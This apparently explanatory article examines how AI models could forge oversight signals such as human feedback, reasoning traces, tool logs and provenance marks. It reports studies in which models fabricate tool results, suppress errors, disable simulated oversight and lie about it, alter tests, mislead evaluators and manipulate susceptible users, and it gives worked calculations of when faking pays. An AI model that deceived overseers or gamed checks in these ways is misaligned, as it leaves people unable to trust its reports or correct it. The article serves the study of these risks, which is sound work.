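# Oversight signals that capable AI models could learn to forge

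## What is an oversight signal, and when is it forged?

An oversight signal is evidence that people or monitoring systems use to judge what an AI model did, why it did it, or who produced a piece of content. Examples include a paid worker's rating of a chatbot's answer, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, the record of the commands it ran, and the watermark in a generated image. Developers train models on some of these signals and consult others when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

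A signal is forged when it looks as it would if the claim behind it were true, but the claim is false. Examples include a comparison that appears to record a person's preference but came from a language model, and a sentence reporting a test that nobody ran. A signal can be forged without intent. Its forging difficulty is the skill, access or effort needed to produce it when the claim is false. More capable models can reduce this difficulty, both for the people who use them and in the models' own outputs.

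### Human feedback and the reward model

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. The model can then continue documents fluently, but it does not reliably follow instructions. Developers correct this with human feedback, which consists of ratings, comparisons, corrections or example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a three-stage procedure. The researchers first trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate example answers that people had written. They then asked people to compare answers to the same prompt, and used the comparisons to train a reward model. This was a copy of the fine-tuned language model without its last layer, so that it produced a single number, the reward, instead of text. Finally, the language model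 wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model learns from each comparison through a simple formula. If a person preferred answer y to answer y′ for the prompt x, training tries to make this quantity small:

−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here r is the reward and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The penalty depends on the difference between the two rewards, not on who made the comparison. When the rewards are equal, σ gives 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.69. The penalty falls to about 0.05 when the preferred answer scores 3 points higher and rises to about 3 when it scores 3 points lower.

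Human judgement is expensive, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a tutorial, presents the reward model as a way to ask for less of it. Developers can also repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the updated model's answers and using them to refine the reward model. Relying on fewer human judgements makes false feedback more consequential, because each comparison, forged or not, influences the scores of many answers that no person will read.

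### Reasoning traces, agents and tool logs

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Overseers read the trace, or have another model read it, for signs of what the model is doing and why. But the model generates the trace the same way it generates the answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the written steps determined the answer, so they may be a fabricated rationale.

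An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a search engine, a database or a command line. The model only writes text, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, runs the tools. When the model writes a request to search for flights, the harness detects the request, runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This loop continues until the model writes a final answer or the harness stops it. Cloudflare, a company that hosts agents, lists handling tool results and saving messages among a harness's duties. The tool log is the saved record of tool calls and their results.

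An agent's closing message is therefore a different kind of evidence from the log, and both differ from the state of the world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the developer of the Claude models, illustrates this with a flight-booking agent. The agent may finish by announcing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome that matters is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. (Anthropic, like many engineers, uses "trace" for the complete record of a run, tool calls included. A reasoning trace is only the reasoning text.)

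### Three routes to forgery

The simplest route is substitution, where someone submits a model's output as human work. This is a particular risk in crowdwork, where many remote workers do small paid tasks online. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on two crowdwork platforms, and its detection rules flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk for using language models. In these cases, the worker falsely claims authorship, while the model only does what the worker asked.

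A model can also produce false evidence without planning to deceive anyone. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) isolates one such situation, in which the model makes a correct request but the tool's response contains nothing usable. The model can then report the failure or assert a value that the tool never returned. Many existing tests of tool use do not distinguish between the two, because neither gives the user the requested value. The study instead uses a judge that classifies responses as honest reports, unfaithful refusals, hedged answers or fabrications.

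Sometimes the harness contributes to the fabrication. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 13 models and found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of the runs it classed as semantically wrong. Among the proprietary models, 469 of these runs contained no tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same output. The harness prioritized the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer stated the result the model expected. The interface made a large difference for one model, Qwen2.5-14B, which issued tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format. The percentages describe fairly old models, such as GPT-4o, in one harness, so they are a poor guide to how often current agents fabricate. The mechanism is more instructive because it shows that a model can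 fabricate tool use without a motive.

The third route is deliberate deception, in which the false evidence serves a goal the model is pursuing, such as finishing a task or avoiding correction. This need not involve consciousness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms, then made false statements about their actions when confronted. The report calls the deceptive outputs that researchers have elicited relatively simple, and the instruction in these tests pushed the models hard towards this behaviour. The tests show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

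A false sentence may look identical whichever of these routes produced it, but the remedy depends on the route. A better harness can prevent a fabrication caused by the order in which software reads a model's text. But a model that deceives in pursuit of a goal might respond to the same repair by finding another way to mislead. It might also behave well whenever it recognises a test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading models are starting to show reliable signs of telling evaluation from deployment.

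A signal can be wrong without being forged. If a worker reads two answers carefully and prefers the worse one, the comparison is still genuine, because a person did weigh the answers. A tool log that stores a wrong reading from a broken sensor is also genuine, because the sensor did return that value. But a reading that a model invents is a forgery even if it happens to be right, because the log is supposed to show what the sensor returned.

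Rules for human researchers also consider the researcher's state of mind. The US health department's research-misconduct rule (HHS, 2025) defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them", excludes honest error, and requires proof that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. That requirement suits a procedure that assigns blame to a person. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent's report first needs to know whether the evidence is sound, and an invented result misleads them just as much when nobody meant it to.

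### What makes a signal informative

In *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008) measures the information in a signal by how much the signal changes probabilities, without reference to anyone's state of mind. He builds on a game devised by the philosopher David Lewis, in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who must choose an act without seeing the state. Neither player needs a mind, and Skyrms counts bacteria among the organisms that signal. The same measure can apply to a rater, a language model and a log file.

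What counts is a ratio: the probability of the signal when the fact holds, divided by its probability when the fact does not hold. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of its runs. A clean report follows 98% of the good runs and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 runs, the 9,800 good ones yield 9,604 clean reports and the 200 bad ones yield 40. Only 40 of the 9,644 clean reports conceal misbehaviour, so a clean report lowers the chance of misbehaviour from 2% to about 0.4%. In terms of odds, the calculation is

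2/98 × 0.20/0.98 ≈ 0.004

Now suppose that bad runs also yield clean reports 98% of the time. The 200 bad runs then produce 196 of the 9,800 clean reports, so the chance of misbehaviour after a clean report is 2%, the same as before seeing it. Clean reports are now worthless as evidence, although good runs produce them as often as before. Suspicious reports are worthless too, because only 4 of 200 (2%) now come from bad runs, compared with 160 of 356 (45%) previously.

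A developer could easily miss the change, because the overall share of clean reports rises from 96.4% to 98%, which looks like an improvement. Anyone who still relies on the old ratio will underestimate the risk behind a clean report by a factor of five. To measure the ratio, the developer needs a set of bad runs identified by some other means, for instance by planting the misbehaviour on purpose.

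### Costly signalling

Lewis's sender and receiver want the same outcome, so the sender has no reason to fake a signal. In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) considered a setting where the sender does have a reason. An employer cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them, but can observe their education. Applicants can acquire education at a cost, and less able applicants would like to pass for able ones. Spence's central condition is that a signal distinguishes applicants only if it costs less for those who are more productive. Otherwise everyone invests in the signal to the same degree.

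In his numerical example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. An amount y of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold y\* and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers skip education if 2 − y\* is less than 1, which happens when y\* is above 1. More productive workers acquire it if 2 − y\*/2 is greater than 1, which happens when y\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and the employer's belief about education proves correct. If education cost both groups y/2, everyone would acquire it at any of these thresholds, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

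Language models have already had this effect on job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Before language models spread, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion, and employers were willing to pay much less for it. In a simulated market where written applications carry no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

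In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the launch of a cover-letter generator on the same platform in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters were which. Employers relied more on reputation scores from past work, which are harder to fake but may disadvantage newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion, so the losses in Galdin and Silbert's simulation remain a projection for a market with no written signal at all. The evidence for the fall in the signal's value is stronger, because both studies observed it directly.

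Spence's employer eventually sees how well each worker performs and can revise a mistaken belief about education. Overseers of AI often lack this feedback. Misbehaviour behind a clean report may never come to light, in which case the overseer keeps trusting clean reports without evidence that they are accurate.

In costly signalling, an honest signal can cost its sender nothing, or even benefit it, provided that the trade-offs the sender faces make exaggeration a losing choice. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) showed this in mathematical models, contradicting biologists' long-held view that animal signals are reliable because they are wasteful. Digital signatures work similarly, since the holder of the secret key can sign a file with very little computation, while anyone without the key faces a practically impossible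 calculation. Forging cost is the cost of producing the false signal, which an honest sender need not bear.

### The four main signals

The main signals used to oversee language models are human feedback, reasoning traces, tool logs and provenance marks. A provenance mark is a watermark, signature or signed record meant to show who or what produced some content. Spoofing means making content carry a mark that misrepresents its origin. Someone other than a signal's author can often alter it.

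| Signal | What it should show | Who writes it | Who could alter it | What a counterfeit looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | A person examined the output and judged it | Paid workers, experts or users | The worker, or a contractor or platform that passes the data on | A plausible rating, comment or example answer that a model wrote |
| Reasoning trace | The considerations that determined the answer | The model | The model, or a developer who trains on, edits or summarises the trace | A sensible argument for the answer that played no part in reaching it |
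| Tool log | Which tool calls ran and what the tools returned | The harness | Anyone who can change the harness or the stored log, including an agent with enough access | An entry for a call that never ran, or a changed result |
| Provenance mark | Who or what produced the content | The generating software, or whoever holds the signing key | Anyone who obtains the key, or who can imitate or remove the watermark | A mark that passes the check on content from a different source |

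## How can training teach a model to produce false evidence?

In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on what the evaluator, whether a person or a reward model, can observe. A wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one if the evaluator can't tell them apart, and training makes both more likely. Training therefore favours making the work look better when that is easier for the model than improving it.

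Training can only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally, so the model must first happen to produce misleading evidence. Whether training then reinforces this behaviour depends on how often the evaluator accepts fake evidence and how much reward honest work would have earned instead.

### When faking starts to pay

Suppose a developer trains an agent to repair faulty programs. The agent can attempt the repair, which succeeds 60% of the time, and report the result truthfully. It can also skip the repair and report a successful test that it never ran. A rater gives a reward of 1 if the repair appears to work and 0 otherwise. The rater always accepts a working repair, but also accepts a fake one with probability e, the rater's error rate.

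| Action | Average value to the developer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the repair and report truthfully | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Report a test that never ran | 0 | e |

Faking brings more reward than honest work once the error rate e exceeds 60%. At an error rate of 50%, the average reward is 0.6 for honest work and 0.5 for faking, so training favours honest work. At 70%, the average for faking rises to 0.7 and training favours faking, although a faked report repairs nothing. The threshold equals the success rate of honest work, so difficult tasks are more vulnerable. If the agent could repair only 10% of the programs, faking would bring more reward at any error rate above 10%.

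A penalty raises the threshold. If the rater deducts c for each fake they catch, faking earns e − c(1 − e) on average. This exceeds the honest success rate p when

e > (p + c) / (1 + c)

A penalty of 1 raises the threshold from 60% to 80% on the easier task and from 10% to 55% on the harder one.

The incentive is stronger for an agent that has already tried and failed, such as one whose tool returned nothing usable. An honest report of failure gets a reward of 0, so without a penalty, a false report has a higher expected reward at any error rate above zero.

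### Raters who see only part of the situation

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises the mechanism in general terms. It distinguishes a run's true value, G, from G_obs, the value a rater would expect the run to have after seeing only part of it. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) ends up maximising the average of G_obs. A rater overestimates a run by max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimates it by max(0, G − G_obs).

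A policy is a model's way of choosing actions. Compared with another policy, it shows deceptive inflation if its apparent value is higher and raters overestimate it more. It shows overjustification if raters underestimate it less but its true value is lower. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting justifying last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They proved that when the policy with the highest apparent value is not the one with the highest true value, it must show at least one of these faults compared with that truly best policy. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

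The paper's main example is an agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. The agent can leave error messages visible or suppress them. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater must guess whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. A rater who thinks concealment is unlikely prefers a log with no message to one with a visible error, so the agent learns to suppress errors. In simulations, the agent stopped suppressing errors when the rater's suspicion reached exactly the level the theory predicted. But in a companion example, where successful installations produce no log messages by default, an overly suspicious rater taught the agent to fill the log with unwanted detail.

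Developers could instead try to model what the rater believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball could interpret their approval as approval of grasping, and reward grasping from then on.

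Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four versions of their installation examples, assuming that the rater's beliefs were known exactly. It produced the best policy in three versions where standard training had failed, although they attribute one success to luck. In the fourth, the agent still suppressed errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppresses errors, so the agent could not learn from the feedback that the rater valued the two cases differently.

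Lang and Forré represent beliefs more simply, as the degree to which a rater thinks each relevant feature is present. They prove that feedback can reveal the rater's true values if the rater's beliefs across all observations cover the combinations of features that can occur. Otherwise, some ambiguity about those values may remain. The work is theoretical, and a developer would still need a way to find out what raters believe.

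### Eliciting latent knowledge

Another approach is to train the model to answer questions about what happened. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is difficult, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after a proposed sequence of actions. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences protect the diamond, while others let it disappear and make the camera show a diamond anyway. If the predictor correctly forecasts the misleading video, its computation must somehow reflect the tampering. This information is the latent knowledge that the developers want to extract.

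They add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases where people are confident of the answer. This training could produce either of two reporters:

- A **direct translator** converts the predictor's information into human terms.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

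Both reporters give the same answers wherever people can judge correctly, so they have the same training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) there. When tampering would fool a person, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces them.

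Christiano and colleagues argue that good performance on checkable cases does not rule out the human simulator, though they do not claim that training would necessarily produce it. They think more sensors and more attentive evaluators would help, but do not want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool them all. They also think it is dangerous to rely on adding sensors faster than the system finds ways around them.

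### Measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets, based on the sensor problem, for testing detectors of measurement tampering. Measurement tampering means manipulating several measurements of an outcome so that they indicate success when the outcome has not occurred. The datasets cover short programs that act on a simulated vault, stories about an AI with a profit target, edited texts, and functions with test cases.

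One example from Roger and colleagues is a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one instead. It passes a test that adds 1 and 1 and another that adds 2 and 2. They call this a fake positive, because every measurement is positive but the function is wrong. A correct function that passes the tests is a real positive.

Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and a harder untrusted part, where they sometimes do not. In the untrusted training data for the vault, 40% of cases were real positives and 10% were fake positives. The detectors had to learn to distinguish real from fake positives without the true outcomes for the untrusted part. One method used cases in which the measurements disagreed, which suggests that tampering had only partly worked.

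Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault data. The disagreement method did best on the stories but was far from perfect, and no method clearly beat the baselines on the functions. The function and text datasets contain no clear traces of failed tampering, which may partly explain the weaker results there. Roger and colleagues also built the fake positives in advance, so no model was learning to evade the detectors. The successes are therefore weak evidence of how these methods would perform against a model whose training rewards evasion.

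### Models that learned to mislead evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the mechanism with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B, a small and now old model, to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They trained another small model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, to write programs. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The programming model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

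The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers had ten. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after the reinforcement learning. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs on questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in overall approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
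|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. Here, training raised the rater's error rate, which was fixed in the program-repair example. An increase from 41.0% to 65.1% would cross that example's 60% threshold. For programming, the evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort does not explain the result.

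The reading model fabricated evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later fabrications more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Incorrect programs became harder to read and more often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct outputs and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is consistent with the flawed reward having caused the problem.

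But the experiment's setup had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage. The software cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer had enough information to determine the answer. As a result, the model usually could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check whether its answers were correct. The software also cut off around a third of the programming prompts.

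Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. They restored the missing text, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, and the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not recur. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn the task, but it does not by itself explain why the original model's accuracy declined. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings.

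Wen and colleagues defended the design in a reply published with the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it. This defence is reasonable for a study of poorly informed evaluators, but the results are still not a good estimate of what happens when developers give the model and the reward model the information they need.

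### Training on users' approval

Developers can also train on feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this by training another small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on conversations with users simulated by language models. They collected conversations, trained the model towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated, and repeated the process with the updated model. The conversations involved emotional support, bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics. The 2024 preprint, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, lists about 30 more specific scenarios and 128,000 starting situations.

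In the booking conversations, the tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It did so even when the error message included a warning against giving false information.

Williams and colleagues also varied the share of users who rewarded harmful answers. In the emotional-support conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users even when they made up only 2% of the total, and it still responded appropriately to the others. It could tell them apart because its stored notes described character traits, such as whether the user was gullible. In follow-up tests where half the users were susceptible, models could also learn to tell users apart from subtler cues, though sometimes less reliably.

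Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It improved scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Filtering training conversations with another language model worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

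Williams and colleagues simulated the users and chose settings where they expected such problems, so the results do not show how common the behaviour is in real products. A model also has less opportunity to target paid raters, because it usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

Evidence from actual use is less detailed. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. It also cites Sharma and colleagues, who analyzed Anthropic's preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or their interaction strengthens this tendency.

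### Misleading behaviour without a plan

All of these results can occur without a model intending to deceive. In the repair example, training would favour faking even if the agent had first done it by accident, so the agent needs no beliefs about the rater. Lang and colleagues use the word "deceptive", but they define it by the false beliefs a policy produces and the reward it gains from them.

Wen and colleagues found one sign that accidental and deliberately trained deception may differ inside the model. They tested a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. In earlier work, such a probe could almost perfectly detect when a model was writing flawed code that it had been deliberately trained to write. On the programs from their own experiment, the probe did little better than guessing. The model may have had no internal representation of misleading anyone, or the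 probe may have missed it.

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a private space to reason and found some text consistent with strategic manipulation. More often, the reasoning justified whatever behaviour training had rewarded. The experiments show that training can produce misleading behaviour, but they neither establish nor rule out that the models adopted deceiving their overseers as a goal.

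### Rewarding honesty

The same mechanism can make a model more honest. In the repair example, the rater could give a reward of 0.3 for a truthful report of failure. Without a penalty for faking, an agent that had tried and failed would then gain from faking only if the error rate exceeded 30%, rather than at any error rate above zero. With a penalty of 1 for each fake caught, the threshold would be 65%. The agent would still get more reward by attempting the repair than by giving up at once.

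A better grader can stop a model from learning to cheat. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model trained to pass software tests learned to alter the tests, with cheating attempts reaching nearly 80%. When the grader penalised changes to the tests, the model learned not to cheat. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a correction to training that would prevent it from increasing the model's agreement with the user's position, while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce.

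Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a second model, the monitor, to look for deception in the full record of an agent's run. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's accusations, and each one it confirms reduces the agent's reward. Their central condition compares the average penalty with Δ, the amount by which a policy's apparent value exceeds its true value:

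average penalty for a dishonest policy > Δ(dishonest policy) − Δ(best honest policy)

If this holds for every dishonest policy and the verifier is perfect, the agent's best strategy is to be honest. In the repair example with an error rate of 70%, Δ is 0.7 for faking and 0 for honest work, so the condition requires an average penalty above 0.7. An average penalty above 0.1 would be enough in that case, because faking earns only 0.1 more than honest work. The condition is stricter than necessary because it ignores the true value that a dishonest policy gives up. A similar guarantee holds with an imperfect verifier if its errors are small enough and the remaining penalty outweighs the gain from deception.

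In experiments with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative in a role-playing task. In a simulated shopping task, it raised the rate of success without deception by 39.8%. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. But the monitor reads the complete record of the agent's actions, and the guarantee depends on that record being accurate.

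## How much paid human feedback is written by language models?

Training on human feedback works as intended only if the feedback comes from people. Estimates of how often crowdworkers use language models in their answers range from 1% of submissions to more than 80% of participants. Almost all of this evidence comes from surveys and writing tasks that academics commissioned. AI developers buy similar work but have published no comparable figures.

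*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) distinguishes partial mediation, where a worker uses a model for part of a task such as translation or wording, from full delegation, where an AI agent completes the study with little or no human oversight. Most published estimates cover workers who consult a chatbot. Estimates for fully automated respondents also vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that they account for under 1% of responses at 12 survey firms, while *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports a 41% failure rate on AI tests at the worst of seven platforms.

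Workers can use a model without forging their feedback. A worker might read two answers, choose one and ask a chatbot to correct the grammar of the explanation, or might paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. Only in the first case has the worker made the comparison. Many studies' figures include both cases because their methods cannot distinguish them.

### Early estimates from a summarising task

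Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, ran a small test on Mechanical Turk around 1 June 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. They paid 44 workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words, a laborious task that a chatbot can do easily. The task came from a 2019 study, so the researchers already had summaries that people had written before ChatGPT.

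The researchers trained a classifier on 128 of these older summaries, the 16 original abstracts and 320 summaries that they generated with ChatGPT. It was right 99% of the time on texts held back from training. The classifier gives each new summary a probability of being model-written, and the researchers counted the summaries that scored above a cut-off. They counted 21 of 46 summaries (46%) with a cut-off of 50%, and 15 (33%) with a cut-off of 98%. The published estimate of 33–46% is the range between these two results. It leaves out sampling error, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 20–45% for the lower figure and 31–61% for the higher one.

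The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Workers had typed only five of the summaries without pasting anything. The classifier labelled all five as human at the stricter cut-off, but five texts are too few to rule out a high rate of false alarms. Workers had pasted text into the other 41. Some had reused parts of the abstract, but 13 of the 41 summaries had little text in common with it, and the classifier flagged 10 of those.

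In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific on 3 July 2023, paying £9 an hour and giving no instructions about language models. They used a classifier to estimate the share of summaries written with a language model. Counting every summary with a probability above 50% gave 33.3%. Averaging the probabilities, after adjusting them to match observed frequencies, gave 35.2%. Correcting the simple count for the classifier's known errors gave 35.4%. The preprint reports 168 workers and the 2025 journal version reports 161, but the percentages are the same.

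On 23 July they ran the task again with 720 new workers, whom they divided among nine versions with different measures to discourage model use. In the version without any such measures, three methods gave very different results:

| Method | Estimated share using a model |
|---|---|
| Classifier | 27.6% |
| Workers' own reports | 15.8% |
| Strict rules, based on implausible speed and text left over from ChatGPT's interface | 10.9% |

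The strict rules miss many cases by design, and self-reports miss many too. Across all nine versions, the rules caught 31 workers, but only 11 of them admitted using a model. Another 31 workers whom the rules had not caught also admitted it.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

A detector can miss model-written texts, and it can raise false alarms on human ones. Its sensitivity is the share of model-written texts that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of human texts that it flags. The total share of flagged texts combines the two:

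flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Rearranging gives the true share of model-written texts:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 30% of texts, and that it catches 90% of those written by language models and wrongly flags 5% of those written by people. The true share written by models is then (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 29%. The flagged share is a good estimate here because the missed texts and the false alarms nearly cancel out.

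Suppose workers disguise the model's text, for instance by rewording it, and this halves the detector's sensitivity, to 45%. If the detector still flags 30% of texts, the true share written by a model is 0.25/0.40, or about 63%. The table shows both cases for 1,000 texts.

| | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written texts | 294 | 625 |
| Model-written texts flagged | 265 | 281 |
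| Human texts flagged | 35 | 19 |
| Total flagged | 300 | 300 |
| Model-written texts among the 700 not flagged | 29 (4%) | 344 (49%) |

A researcher who sees only the flags cannot tell these cases apart, and collecting more texts would not help. In the second case, discarding every flagged text would still leave a dataset about half written by models. To find out which case applies, the researcher has to test the detector on disguised texts of known origin.

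False alarms distort the estimate more when few texts are model-written. If a detector that catches 90% of model-written texts flags 8% of all texts, the true share is about 8% when the false-alarm rate is 1%, but only about 3.5% when it is 5%. If the false-alarm rate is 8%, the result is consistent with no model use.

For the first Prolific test, the correction changed the estimate by only two percentage points, because the classifier made few errors on the texts that Veselovsky and colleagues used to measure its accuracy. The model-written texts in that set were unedited output from ChatGPT and GPT-4. If many workers edited the output before submitting it, the classifier's sensitivity would have been lower and the true share would have been higher than 35%.

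### Surveys and keystroke records

More recent studies have used ordinary surveys and relied more on workers' behaviour than on their prose. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin recruited 250 people in the United States in July and August 2025. Their survey used multiple-choice and open-ended questions to ask what people thought about drones collecting their data. The standard version took about five minutes and paid $1.25. Participants on both platforms needed an approval rate above 98% on earlier work.

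Xu and Malkin flagged participants who had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who had pasted text at least once per open-ended question, or who admitted using a model. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

The Prolific figure represents four of 50 people, so the rate among similar participants could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, the rules flagged 41 of 49 people, and the gap between the platforms is far too large to be a sampling accident. But some of those 41 may not have used a model. Of the Mechanical Turk participants, 38.8% said they had used one, and Xu and Malkin suspect that some were clicking at random. About 41% also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that they were working together. No Prolific participants had related addresses, and none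 admitted using a model, including those the copying rules had flagged.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) gives a similar figure for Prolific from a larger sample. About 9% of 928 participants in three studies between May and July 2025 submitted answers that they probably had not composed in the survey, although the studies included measures to deter this. The researchers flagged participants who pasted text or pressed far fewer keys than their answers required, then compared each flagged answer with the keystrokes by hand to judge whether the participant could have typed it. The keystrokes cannot show whether an answer the participant did not type came from a chatbot or from another person.

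Some studies report much higher rates based on weaker evidence. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* reports signs of model use in up to 45% of submissions in the research group's own studies. *A Penny for Your Prompts* treats this figure as an upper bound because it includes people who copied or pasted text for any reason. In that paper's own data, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted something at least once, but Xu and Malkin did not consider this alone sufficient evidence of model use.

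Other researchers have asked participants directly whether they use language models. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of Prolific users that promised not to exclude anyone from future studies for admitting model use. About two-thirds said they had never used a language model to answer open-ended questions, about a quarter said they sometimes did, and fewer than 10% said they did very often. The most common reason for using one was difficulty expressing their thoughts. Because the survey asked about people's habits, it does not show what share of the resulting text came from a model.

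### Matching chat histories to submissions

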